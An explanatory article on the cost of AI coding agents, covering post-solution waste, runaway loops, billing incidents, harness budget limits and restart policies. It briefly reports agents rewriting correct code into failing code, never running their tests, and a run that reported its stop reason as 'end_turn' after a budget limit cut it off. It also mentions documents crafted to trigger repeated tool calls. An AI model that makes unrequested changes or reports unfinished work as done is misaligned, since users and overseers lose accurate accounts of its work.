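After solving the problem, an agent still needs a few tokens to run the tests and submit, so GPT-5.5 was close to the minimum. Gemma, a small open-weight model, was the only one that typically wrote more after solving the problem than before. When it replaced one passing Python solution with another, more than half of the changes were cosmetic or meant to make the code faster, which the task did not require. In one run, it rewrote a correct solution that it had flagged as possibly too slow, and eventually submitted code that failed.

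In 44 of its runs, Gemma wrote a correct solution but never got a passing test result, and in 43 of those it never ran the test script. The 16 such runs in Python continued for a median of 45,518 output tokens after the first correct version. A rule that tells the agent to stop when the tests pass cannot help if the agent doesn't run them. The harness would have to run the script itself after each edit, which is easy here but much harder in a project with incomplete tests.

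Wu and colleagues expect this waste to be worse in ordinary development, where agents have less guidance. They may be right, but the extra spending would also be harder to call waste. On a SWE-bench task, the agent cannot see the tests that will grade its patch, so it has good reason to keep checking one that is already correct.

*Termination Lag* (2026) examined what agents do after their first correct patch on repository tasks. Between 48 and 63% of the remaining turns went to verification, such as running tests and building the project, and 15 to 29% went to exploration. Some agents broke the correct patch and never recovered it.

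Much of this checking looks pointless only in hindsight. It adds expense when the first edit is already correct, but the agent can't yet identify those runs. Among runs that reached a correct patch at some point, the first edit was correct in 38 to 82%, depending on the agent and benchmark. An agent that always submitted its first edit would therefore have lost 18 to 62% of those correct patches.

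### Why the cost of failure is not all avoidable

Spending on failed runs has the same problem, because nobody knows that a run has failed until it ends. Suppose a bug fix is worth $20 to a company, and an agent that costs $2 per attempt succeeds a quarter of the time. The company pays an average of $8 per fix. Three quarters of that money goes to failed runs, but the company could have avoided spending it only by not trying, and then it would not have the fix.

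An agent's spending is avoidable if it comes after someone could have predicted that the run would fail. Repeated errors are an obvious signal to try. Li and colleagues counted an error as repeated when the first error line of a failing output matched an earlier one, ignoring numbers, memory addresses and file paths. In their profile of 60 tasks, 51% of all spending came after a run had first repeated an error, which is a reason to consider stopping runs at that point.

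However, 36 of the 50 successful runs also repeated an error. More than half of the spending after a first repeated error was on runs that later succeeded, so at most about a quarter of total spending was on failed runs after they had repeated an error. If the harness had stopped every run at its first repeated error, and none of the stopped runs had a working fix by then, spending would have fallen to 49% of its actual level and solved tasks from 50 to 14. Each solved task would have cost about 75% more.

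These figures cover a single run of each task, but the pattern is not unusual. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

Even a run that looks hopeless can recover. On one OCaml problem, Gemma made 14 changes in a row without passing any more tests, and for several turns it resubmitted code identical to earlier attempts. Then it found and fixed the type error that had stopped the code from compiling, and passed every test with the algorithm it had used all along.

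## How do loops run away in deployed systems, and how often?

A runaway loop keeps making costly calls because it has no effective stopping condition. On a benchmark, the harness usually stops a stuck run at its turn limit, so the damage is small. Deployed software may lack such a limit or have it in the wrong place. Researchers can look for this flaw in the code before anyone loses money.

### Loops with no bound in the code

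In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for what they call infinite agentic loops. In such a loop, the program can return to the same point repeatedly, each pass makes a costly call or adds to stored state such as the history, and no effective bound covers the repeated path. Every agent loop repeats and costs money, so the failure is the missing bound. "Infinite" is a little misleading, because most of these loops probably end on most runs, though nothing guarantees that they will.

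Their tool, IAL-Scan, analyses a project's code without running it, in four steps:

1. It translates the project into a common list of facts: where the loops are, which lines call a model or tool, what adds to the history, and which limits exist. This is necessary because agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) often hide the loop. In the framework LangGraph, a developer can create one by declaring that step A leads to step B and step B leads back to A, with no `while` or `for` anywhere in the code.
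2. It connects these facts in a graph and looks for cycles, meaning groups of steps from which the program can get back to where it started. It discards cycles that the agent cannot reach, and cycles that do nothing costly.
3. For each remaining cycle, it works out what decides whether the program goes round again. This could be a counter, but it could also be the model's output, a tool's result or an error.
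4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle.

The check in step 4 has to find a limit on the loop itself, because a limit on an inner loop doesn't limit the outer one. Suppose a writing agent has a cap of ten turns per draft, and a reviewing agent sends drafts back until one is good enough. Nothing limits the number of drafts, so the outer loop is unbounded.

The analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out the ones that looked harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers checked each report by hand and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. So 91.9% of the reports were correct, and about 0.7% of all the projects analyzed had at least one confirmed failure.

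One of the 68 is in an open-source project called bisheng, in a function that sends requests to models from the company Moonshot. Each response carries a label, the finish reason, which shows why the model stopped writing. The function works like this:

- It sends the history to the model and reads the finish reason.
- If the model has requested a web search, it adds the request and its details to the history.
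- It repeats both steps for as long as the finish reason is "tool_calls" or is missing.

The function has no counter or timeout, so the loop ends only when the model answers without requesting a tool. If the model kept asking to search, it would receive a longer history each time, and each call would cost more than the last. If the model requests a tool other than search, a `break` exits only an inner loop, and the outer loop sends the model the same history again.

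The 68 failures fall into six patterns.

| What repeats | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| A retry after an error or a rejected output | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Messages between agents in a group chat | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle of workflow steps | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent as new input | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation to, or evaluation by, another agent | 5 | 4 |

It is easy to write a retry loop that may never end. LiteRAG, for example, asks a model for a plan and asks again if it cannot parse the answer. If the model always formatted its plan badly, LiteRAG could repeat the same request forever. An assistant published by NVIDIA also retries without a limit. When the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" to the history and tries again.

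Ye and Tan found iteration caps in all eight frameworks they compared. But according to Hou and colleagues, developers leave the cap out, set it to a value that has no effect, or attach it to the wrong loop.

### What the count leaves out

Each of the 68 confirmed failures is a loop that the code allows to run forever. The reviewers confirmed them by reading the code, which doesn't show how often any of them has run away, and some may never have. Hou and colleagues also consider an outsider who triggers a loop deliberately, for instance with a document written to cause repeated tool calls. Such an attack could make a loop expensive even if it is harmless in normal use.

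The count omits runaway loops that can't be detected from source code. An agent with a cap of 1,000 turns that makes the same useless call 877 times has a bound, so IAL-Scan would not report it, although its owner might well call it a runaway. The corpus is also limited to Python projects built with eight frameworks and includes agents of all kinds, so it provides little evidence about coding agents with their own harnesses, such as Claude Code.

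Precision is the share of reports that are correct, so it doesn't measure how many failures the tool missed. Hou and colleagues also gave the 264 projects with candidates to Codex, and to GPT-5.5 one file at a time. They reviewed 239 additional places that these two methods had flagged and found seven real failures that IAL-Scan had missed. Seven is few compared with 68, but nobody made this comparison for the other 6,285 projects, where the analysis had found no candidates. The filtering also varies between runs. IAL-Scan reported 64 and then 60 of the 68 when the researchers repeated it. So 0.7% is closer to a minimum for this corpus than to an estimate.

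### A formal check for loops that cannot end cleanly

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, approaches the problem from the theory of programming languages. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs consist of functions with declared types of input and output. A model call is a function from text to text. The agent's loop is an operator written fixₙ, where n is the maximum number of passes, and two rules define it:

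fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v

Here *e* is one pass of the loop and *v* is the current state. Each pass receives the state and a way to run the loop again, but with one pass fewer remaining. At zero, the loop returns the state as it is. A run therefore ends after at most n passes, whatever the model outputs, provided that every model call and tool call ends. (A hung command breaks that assumption.)

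A run therefore costs at most n times its most expensive call. In Liu's example, 20 passes at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. This limit is less useful for coding agents because their calls become more expensive as the history grows. In the earlier example with 10,000 starting tokens and 1,000 added per turn, a 20-turn run used 390,000 input tokens, but multiplying the first call's input by 20 gives only 200,000. Using the last call instead gives a valid ceiling of 580,000, but the developer has to know in advance how long the history will get.

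The calculus also provides a check for loops with no terminating branch. In Liu's model, an agent goes round the loop again after calling an ordinary tool, and stops after calling a special `terminate` tool, which returns the state unchanged. Without a `terminate` tool, every branch leads back to the start. The check then reports an error if it finds no other way for the loop to stop, and a warning if the only way is to reach its limit on passes.

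Liu ran the check on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub, and 483 of them listed no terminating tool. For 300 of those, the framework supplies its own stopping rule. Another 95 had only a cap, and the remaining 88, about 10.5% of all the files, had no stop that the check could find.

Liu's result does not show that a tenth of agents can loop forever, because a configuration file is often only part of the program, and the Python code beside it may contain the stopping rule. Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of these loop errors are false alarms, but the 50 errors that Liu checked by hand concerned missing prompts, missing models and step limits. Of those, 23 were false alarms because something outside the file supplied the missing setting. Liu's headline result is that 94.1% of the files are "structurally incomplete", but Liu makes clear that an incomplete file does not imply a program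 that fails.

### Reported incidents

The evidence for how much runaway spending has cost is a handful of reported bills, and a large bill can have causes other than a loop.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent $1,000 on a coding project in one weekend. He noticed when he happened to check his usage dashboard at dinner. His prepaid balance would normally have acted as a hard limit, but the account automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. He also had no personal limit, although many of his staff do.

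Jenkins blames the agent's own mistakes, a poor choice of models, and conversations that drifted toward things he did not want. He was encouraging the agent along the way, so the waste probably did not come from a runaway loop.

A much more expensive case, which did involve a loop, comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. It is also the subject of the headline in Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial-services company had an agent that corrected anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came to a corrupted value, the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges before anyone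 noticed. The incident, which involved no attacker, also disrupted live transactions.

These figures work out to more than four calls per second, at an average of about $3.30 each. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's list price, $3.30 pays for about 1.1 million new input tokens. An agent making ordinary model calls one after another would be slower and cost less, so some of the calls probably ran in parallel or went to other paid services. A loop like this spends $100 every seven seconds, too fast for someone who checks a dashboard once a day to catch it in time.

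An agent can also overspend without looping. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a developer on OpenAI's community forum describes splitting a large image and video job among ten Codex sessions. One session reached the developer's subscription limit and continued through metered access, which charges by use. It spent about $453 in one day. The developer, who had set a $600 limit, discovered the spending on the billing dashboard, and the bill for July came to $812.47. The job would have ended eventually, but a limit on one account did not limit the task.

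### Large bills without a loop

The largest well-documented bill was for intended work rather than a runaway loop. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw and now works at OpenAI, published a dashboard showing $1,305,088.81 of spending in 30 days, which OpenAI pays for. Tom's Hardware reports that about 100 Codex agents, run by a team of three, made 7.6 million requests in that time. The agents reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws, removed duplicate issues and wrote fixes.

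Even if that work was not worth $1.3 million, it does not follow that a loop ran away, and the total alone cannot show whether one did. Steinberger's agents spent 26 times as much as the accounting agent, but they spent it far more slowly, at about $1,800 an hour. A sudden jump in the rate of spending is probably a better warning sign than a large total, although a team that starts a hundred agents at once will also cause a jump.

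An even larger figure, $500 million in a single month, has much weaker support. It comes from one sentence in Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026), in which an unnamed consultant describes an unnamed client. The stated cause is that the client had set no usage limits on its employees' Claude licences, with no mention of a loop. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure three weeks later as a consultant's claim. By August, Lichtenberg was attributing it to Amazon, which Axios had not named.

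The amount is also hard to reconcile with other reports. Landymore (2026), in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, cites a Ramp AI Index finding that the heaviest business users spend around $7,500 per employee per month. At that rate, spending $500 million in a month would require about 67,000 employees. That is possible at a very large company, but one anonymous remark does not establish that it happened. Even if it did, it would be evidence about missing employee limits rather than runaway agents.

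### From leaderboards to caps

Some of the high spending was deliberate policy. Amazon had a leaderboard that ranked employees by token use, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Employees at such companies have a reason to use more tokens even when the work doesn't need them. One technology chief told Axios that employees were asking AI models about the weather.

In 2026, several companies reversed course and tried to curb AI use. Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months, and its chief operating officer said the spending was getting harder to justify. The company soon capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. Landymore reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards. Constantin (2026) adds in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta was reining in staff spending on AI tools, AT&T had limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, and Walmart was also capping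 use.

These decisions show that total spending had become a problem for large companies, but not that loops caused it. Ordinary use by thousands of people, with agents that make many calls per task, would produce the same bills.

A monthly cap is also a loose limit on any single run. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, a task from SWE-bench Verified cost an average of 53.5 cents with Claude 4 Sonnet. At that price, Uber's $1,500 cap allows about 2,800 tasks, and one stuck agent could spend the full amount. Jenkins's spending for the whole weekend would have fit under the cap. A cap on employee spending would probably not have covered the accounting agent, because it ran as part of the company's own systems.

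### How often does it happen?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate of runaway loops per run in deployed systems. Hou and colleagues counted projects and Liu counted configuration files, but neither count can be converted to a rate per run, because some projects may run far more often than others. The reported incidents don't come with a total number of runs either. They also overrepresent large bills, because journalists cover those and companies have little reason to publicise small ones.

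In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 100-turn limit in 66 of 300 runs on the harder benchmark. But that figure is for one older model on tasks chosen to be difficult, and a run that reaches its limit may have been making slow progress. To estimate the rate for deployed agents, someone who operates many of them would have to record why each run ended and examine a sample of those that reached a limit.

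Even a very low rate of runaway loops could matter. If one run in 10,000 became a loop like the accounting agent's and cost $50,000, the average cost of a run would rise by $5, about ten times the cost of an ordinary benchmark task.

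## How is a limit enforced while the agent runs?

The $50,000 accounting agent spent money too fast for a person to stop it. To catch a loop like that, the harness, or a program between the harness and the provider, has to check the budget before every call. But nobody knows exactly what a call will cost until the response arrives.

### Reserve first, charge afterwards

The harness can avoid this problem by calculating the most the next call could cost and reserving that amount.

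```
before each model call:
    worst = input tokens × highest input price
          + maximum output tokens × output price

    lock the ledger
        if spent + reserved + worst > budget:
            unlock the ledger, refuse the call, begin the exit routine
        reserved = reserved + worst
    unlock the ledger

    response = call the model with that maximum output

    lock the ledger
        spent = spent + true cost of the response
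        reserved = reserved − worst
    unlock the ledger
```

The ledger records what the run has spent and reserved. The lock lets only one call at a time check and change the ledger, so two calls can't reserve the same money. If a call fails without reporting its cost, the harness should keep the reservation, because the provider may still charge for the call.

Suppose a run has a budget of $2 and is billed at Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices. The history has reached 80,000 tokens, and a response can be up to 32,000 tokens. If the prompt cache has expired, the input costs $0.30, including the charge for caching it again. The longest possible response costs $0.48, so the next call could cost up to $0.78. A normal call, with a working cache and 500 tokens of output, costs about $0.035.

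If the harness checks the budget only after each call, a run that has spent $1.95 is still under the limit and can make another call. In the worst case, that call brings the total to $2.73 before the harness stops the run.

Checking the budget before each call isn't enough if calls run in parallel. Suppose a run with a $2 budget has spent $1.00, and ten subagents are each about to make a call that could cost up to $0.78. Any one of these calls would bring the total to at most $1.78, so the harness allows all ten, and together they could bring it to $8.80. If the harness instead reserves the maximum cost of a call before starting it, the first call brings the committed total to $1.78, and the other nine have to wait until that call finishes and the harness releases the unused part of its reservation.

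The disadvantage is that the harness may refuse calls that would have stayed within the limit. In this example, it refuses the next call once spending passes $1.22, although that call would probably have cost 3.5 cents. Lowering the maximum response to 4,000 tokens reduces the worst-case cost of a call to $0.36, so the run can continue until it has spent $1.64.

Microsoft describes a similar check in TokenOps, its open-source tool for controlling the cost of agent runs. If the next call could cost more than the remaining budget, TokenOps lowers the limit on response length, or halts the run if that isn't enough. An early version kept a separate count in each process, so two agents sharing a $2 cap could spend $4. Microsoft fixed this with a shared ledger, but by default each process still reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared total after the call. This avoids a network delay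 before every call, but parallel calls can probably still exceed the cap.

### Layers of limits

A limit can apply to a single call, a run, a user or project, or the whole account.

| Layer | Typical limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Maximum output tokens | A response that goes on far too long | A loop of short calls |
| One run | Turns, money or time | A loop within the run | A script that keeps starting new runs |
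| One user or project | Money per day or month | Heavy use across many runs | One run that spends the whole allowance |
| Whole account | Money per month | A bill the company can't afford | Everything spent before the cap |

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a similar arrangement in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, with limits per cycle of the agent's loop, per task and per day, all checked before the call. It also recommends slowing an agent's requests as the daily budget runs low. That gives people more time to react, but a slowed loop still spends money, so it also needs a cutoff. The guidance recommends services that AWS sells and gives no measurements of how well they work.

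Some gateways (programs that pass requests from agents to providers) can refuse requests once a team or project reaches its budget, and Microsoft's own comparison includes three of them. Microsoft's claim is therefore too strong in general when it argues that a monthly cap cannot stop a runaway run because the cap acts on a total known only after the run has finished.

A better reason is that under a cap like Uber's, one stuck agent can spend the whole month's allowance. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, a $3,000 cap would have lasted less than four minutes. It would still have saved the company about $47,000, but everyone else on the account would have had no budget for the rest of the month. A $20 limit on the run would have stopped the loop in about a second and a half and left the rest of the budget for other users.

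### Should accounts have a hard cap by default?

Monthly caps are still useful as a last defence, but many services have offered only warnings. Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer opts out. Coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, such as paid data services and hosted applications, and a warning email does not stop the charges while the customer is asleep.

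The main objection to a cap is that a business may not want its application to fail because it exceeded a budget. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, and he would let customers remove the cap by ticking a clearly worded box. A default cap seems right for personal projects and new accounts. A busy online shop could lose more from an outage than from the bill, but it could tick the box, whereas a beginner may not know that a cap is needed. Branden Jenkins's automatic top-ups show what can happen when spending is uncapped by default.

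Cloud providers have begun to offer such caps. Google Cloud launched one in July 2026, and AWS announced a monthly spending limit in September, at first for a limited number of customers. When a project reaches AWS's limit, AWS pauses it for the rest of the month.

AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* defines five levels of maturity. Companies at the lowest level discover overruns through monthly bills, those at the second have account-wide budgets with alerts, and those at the third enforce limits on each cycle, task and day.

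### Controls in current tools

| Tool | What it can limit | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, in scripts | Turns and estimated dollars | The run ends with an error, and the user can resume the session |
| Codex `/goal` | Tokens | Work on the goal stops |
| LangGraph | Steps through the graph | The program raises an error |
| mini-SWE-agent | Turns and dollars | The run ends |
| OpenCode | No built-in turn or cost limit | The user needs an outside limit, such as a timer |

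Claude Code's turn and dollar caps work only in its non-interactive mode, which scripts use. Anthropic sets no turn limit by default. The dollar cap uses Claude Code's estimate of the cost, which can differ from the bill. Claude Code checks the cap after each response, so spending can exceed it by the cost of that response, plus whatever running subagents spend before they stop. Anthropic therefore advises users to leave headroom.

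In a test described in LinuxJedi's *When the Docs Fall Short*, Claude Code had a cap of one cent but spent 8.4 cents on a request for an essay about bees. It sent Claude Opus 4.7 about 31,800 tokens, nearly all of them its own instructions and tool descriptions, and got 48 tokens back. The input alone cost more than the cap, so a check before the call would have blocked it. An overshoot of 7 cents would hardly matter with a $5 cap, but checking only after the call leads to larger overshoots late in a run, when the long history makes each call more expensive.

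LangGraph counts "supersteps", rounds in which one or more parts of the graph run. A model call and the tool call that follows it usually take two supersteps, so a limit of 40 allows about 20 turns. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that a graph often reaches the limit because of an infinite loop. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains how to raise the limit. Raising it is reasonable for a long task but only makes an infinite loop more expensive.

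### Common faults

A retry can reset the count. If a user resumes a Claude Code session, earlier spending does not count toward the new cap, so a script that resumes the session five times with the same $2 cap can spend $12 or slightly more. According to Anthropic, the `/clear` command also resets the budget, and in some setups a queued message starts a new turn count. The script should keep one total for the whole task and give each attempt only what remains.

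Tool calls can also incur charges that the harness does not count. An agent might rent a server with one short command that uses very few tokens, and the charges would continue after the harness stopped the agent. AWS recommends a separate cap on tool calls, since each one can add an outside charge and more text for the model to read. A cap on calls doesn't help much if one call can start something expensive, so the harness should also count what the tool charges, or the account that pays for it should have a hard spending cap.

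A limit can fail because it is checked at the wrong point. Suppose a nightly script checks the day's spending, starts an agent, and checks again when the agent returns. If the agent gets stuck in a loop, it never returns, and the second check never runs. AWS advises putting cost controls outside the agent's control loop so that the model cannot change or bypass them, but they still have to run before every call.

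The most misleading fault is reporting partial work as finished. LinuxJedi's run ended with a budget-limit error, but its "stop reason" was `end_turn`, which normally means the model finished its response. A script that read only that field would have recorded a success. The main token counts were also zero, though the run had cost 8.4 cents. Anthropic tells developers to check the result's subtype, which shows whether the run succeeded or hit a limit, before reading its output.

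### Stopping without losing the work

A hard stop can throw away useful work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, to write 17 engineering programs. Each run was limited to 2 million tokens, 200 turns and two hours. In the OpenHands harness, 83 of 510 runs reached the token or time limit, compared with 9 of 510 in a simpler harness.

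On one task, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five attempts when it had to write the program in a single response. In OpenHands, where it could run and revise its code, it used up the token budget in all five attempts without submitting a program. Hamdi and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, so the score can't show whether any of them had already produced a correct program.

A harness can avoid some of this loss with a fixed exit routine:

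1. Refuse new model calls, and finish or undo any change that is half done, such as a database update.
2. Save the edited files on a separate branch, along with the history.
3. Run the completion test, which normally costs no tokens.
4. Report which limit ended the run, what it cost, what changed, and which tests still fail.
5. Pass the task to a person, who can add money, narrow the task or abandon it.

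For the leap-year bug, the report might read "Out of budget at turn 31, after $1.97. Changed `dates.py`. The leap-year test passes, but two older tests fail." A program can fill this in from its records. If the model has to write the summary, the harness needs to reserve at least one turn and enough money for it. A Claude Code run that uses its last permitted turn on a tool call ends without a final response.

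The harness has to save the work before it stops. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the developer nirgi describes losing an agent's partial answer when LangGraph's step limit raised an error. As far as nirgi could tell, the program did not return the intermediate state to the calling code.

Claude Code restores the full history when a user resumes a session, but the user still pays for the model to read it. If a person takes a day to decide, the cache will have expired, so in the 80,000-token example the input for the first call would cost about 30 cents instead of 2 or 3.

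To avoid a hard stop, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget, shortens the prompt and tells the agent to answer from what it has. If the run still reaches its cap, TokenOps blocks every later call until a person resumes the run, so an automatic retry cannot get around the limit. Switching models loses the prompt cache, and answering early works better for a research summary than for a program that is still missing half its functions.

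Microsoft reports that these controls cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents in 27 trials, while the share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. Microsoft was testing its own tool and compared it with no controls at all, so a plain cap might have achieved much of the saving. A run that finishes within the cap can also give a wrong answer, and Microsoft acknowledges that TokenOps cannot check whether answers are correct.

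### Telling the agent what remains

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown that warns an agent before its budget runs out by showing it how many tokens it has left for the whole task. The countdown is a soft limit, while the hard limit, `max_tokens`, cuts off each response separately once it reaches that many tokens. Most of Anthropic's newer models support the countdown through the API, but Claude Code does not.

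The countdown is also a poor measure of cost, because it counts text only once, when the model writes it or first reads it. In the earlier 80-turn example, the countdown would fall by about 80,000 tokens while the model processed nearly 4 million. If the harness shortens the history itself, it must send the provider the remaining budget, or the countdown restarts from the full amount.

The clearest sign that such reminders matter comes from *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of code reuse. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. In mini-SWE-agent, each agent could run up to 120 commands and spend up to $5 on each stage of a project. Without a running count of the commands they had used, agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing, so Ma and colleagues added the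 count to the output of every command.

They mention this when describing their set-up and don't give failure rates with and without the count, so the size of the effect is unknown. The effect is plausible, though, because an agent that isn't shown how many commands it has used has no basis for deciding when to start writing. Adding the count takes almost no effort, so a harness with a turn limit should probably include it.

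### Which limit ends the run?

When a run has several limits, the tightest one may be the only one that matters. In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and o3, improved programs that then competed against each other in games. In each round, an agent had 30 turns and $1 to edit its program, and after every turn it saw how much of each it had used. Agents almost never reached the $1 limit, but some models often ran out of turns.

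This doesn't show that money limits are unnecessary. With the starting context and growth per turn from the earlier worked example, the input for 30 turns would cost about 33 cents at Sonnet's prices, so a run would normally reach the turn limit before the $1 limit. Yang and colleagues also wanted the $1 limit to discourage agents from filling their history with whole files, and if it does, few runs will reach it.

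In the engineering study, by contrast, the extra $75 cap on each OpenHands run added almost no protection. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest output price of the six models, at $33 per million tokens. Even if it had used all 2 million tokens in its budget for output, the run would have cost $66.

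## Where should a limit be set?

A tighter limit saves money on runs that would fail anyway, but it also stops some that would have succeeded. Where to set it depends on how long successful runs take, what a solution is worth, and whether a second attempt can make up for stopping the first too early.

### Cost per success

Suppose the harness stops each run at a fixed limit and, if the run hasn't succeeded, starts again from scratch. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding within the limit, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Therefore:

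expected cost per success = mean cost of a limited attempt ÷ its chance of success

Take an agent whose runs succeed at turn 20 in 60% of cases, at turn 60 in 20%, and never in the remaining 20%.

| Limit | Mean turns per attempt | Chance of success | Turns per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 20 | 60% | 33 |
| 60 turns | 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 36 | 80% | 45 |
| 200 turns | 0.6 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 64 | 80% | 80 |

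The 20-turn limit uses the fewest turns per success, although it stops a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. Only half of the runs still going after turn 20 eventually succeed, and those need another 40 turns. Continuing therefore takes 80 turns per success, compared with 33 for starting again.

The gap is wider in dollars because later turns re-read a longer history. With the context sizes and cached prices from the earlier worked example, the input for each success costs about $0.33, $0.60 and $2.15.

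### When the slow runs are harder tasks

The example assumes that the length of a run depends on luck. Suppose instead that it depends on the task. Out of 100 bugs, 60 always take 20 turns, 20 always take 60, and the agent can't solve the other 20. The first round of attempts would look the same, but restarting the 40 unsolved bugs with the same 20-turn limit would use 800 turns and solve none of them. Raising the limit to 60 would use 1,600 extra turns and solve 20 more bugs, an average of 80 extra turns per bug.

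Real tasks are somewhere in between. Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report data in *FC-SWE* that show how far off the simple formula can be. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, up to eleven attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. After a failure, the harness restored the repository and showed the model its failed patch and the test output.

| Attempts allowed | Tokens per task | Resolve rate | Tokens per additional solved task |
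|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 million | 27.9% | 8.4 million |
| 5 | 8.22 million | 50.7% | 26 million |
| 10 | 13.57 million | 60.5% | 54 million |

If every attempt at every task had carried the same 27.9% chance of success as the first, five attempts would have solved 81% of the tasks and ten would have solved 96%. The later attempts went mostly to tasks the model was less likely to solve, so each additional solution cost more than the last.

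These figures are also optimistic, because the harness used the benchmark's hidden tests to decide when to stop. Without such tests, a person would have to work out which of the ten patches was right.

After a failed first attempt, the model solved 11.6% of the tasks when shown its failure and 13.7% when it started fresh, so the feedback did not help. Liufu and colleagues then trained a version of the model to recover from failed attempts, and it solved 19.0% with feedback and 17.0% with a fresh start. The trained model passed 60% with 5.08 million tokens per task.

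### Restarting without knowing how long runs take

*Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) analyses when to restart a randomised program whose running time varies by chance. Restarting at one fixed cutoff is optimal, but choosing that cutoff requires knowing the distribution of running times. When the distribution is unknown, the paper proposes attempts of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 units and so on, and proves that the expected total time is within a logarithmic factor of the time achieved with the best cutoff.

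With a unit of 20 turns, a bug that always takes 60 turns would fall to the seventh attempt, after 220 turns in total. That is nearly four times as long as one uninterrupted run, but a fixed cutoff of 20 would never solve it. (On an impossible task the schedule goes on forever, so it still needs a budget.)

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) tested the schedule on a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised programs. The schedule needed 1.1 to 1.8 times as many iterations as the best fixed cutoff. The extra iterations seem acceptable, because the best cutoff ranged from 12 to 24 iterations depending on the target, and nobody could have known it beforehand. A developer with a queue of different bugs has the slightly different problem of choosing one schedule for a whole set of tasks. Streeter, Golovin and Smith give methods for this in *Restart Schedules for Ensembles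 of Problem Instances* (2007).

If the total budget is fixed, restarting makes sense only when a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed with the remaining budget than the current one. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) prove that restarting at any given cutoff can do better or worse than letting a run continue, depending on when runs tend to finish. They also recorded five attempts of up to 30 model calls by each of two models on seven SWE-bench Verified issues, then used the records to simulate restarts. Restarting after 16 calls raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 2.3 percentage points but lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's by 42.3 points, because DeepSeek often finished after call 16.

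Even Luna's gain came from a single failed attempt, and it vanished when Jain and Vedam added twelve more tasks. To test whether Luna needed longer runs, they made 20 new attempts, with a limit of 60 calls, on four tasks where it had failed all five attempts. None succeeded after call 30, but with so few attempts, the true rate of success after that point could be as high as 14%.

Other simulations also give little support to early restarts. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared 224 ways of restarting some runs after 20,000 tokens under a hard cap. Only one led to more solved tasks than letting every run continue, and the gain was 0.0033 percentage points. A restarted run has less budget left and has to explore the repository again. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates that a fixed restart at step 10 would lower the success rate by 7 points, while restarting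 only the failing runs at a well-chosen point would raise it by 13. However, someone would have to recognise the failing runs in time.

### Limits based on the length of past runs

Gao and Peng (2026), in *More with Less*, tested limits by running Trae Agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They first let every run continue until the agent declared itself done, and counted the turns. With Claude, a quarter of the runs finished within 44 turns, half within 52 and three quarters within 64.

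They then used those percentiles as hard limits on turns, and after each turn the harness showed the agent how many it had left. In a third set of runs, the agent started with a lower limit and automatically got one extension if it ran out of turns before finishing. The table gives the resolve rate and total cost for all 100 tasks.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
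| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
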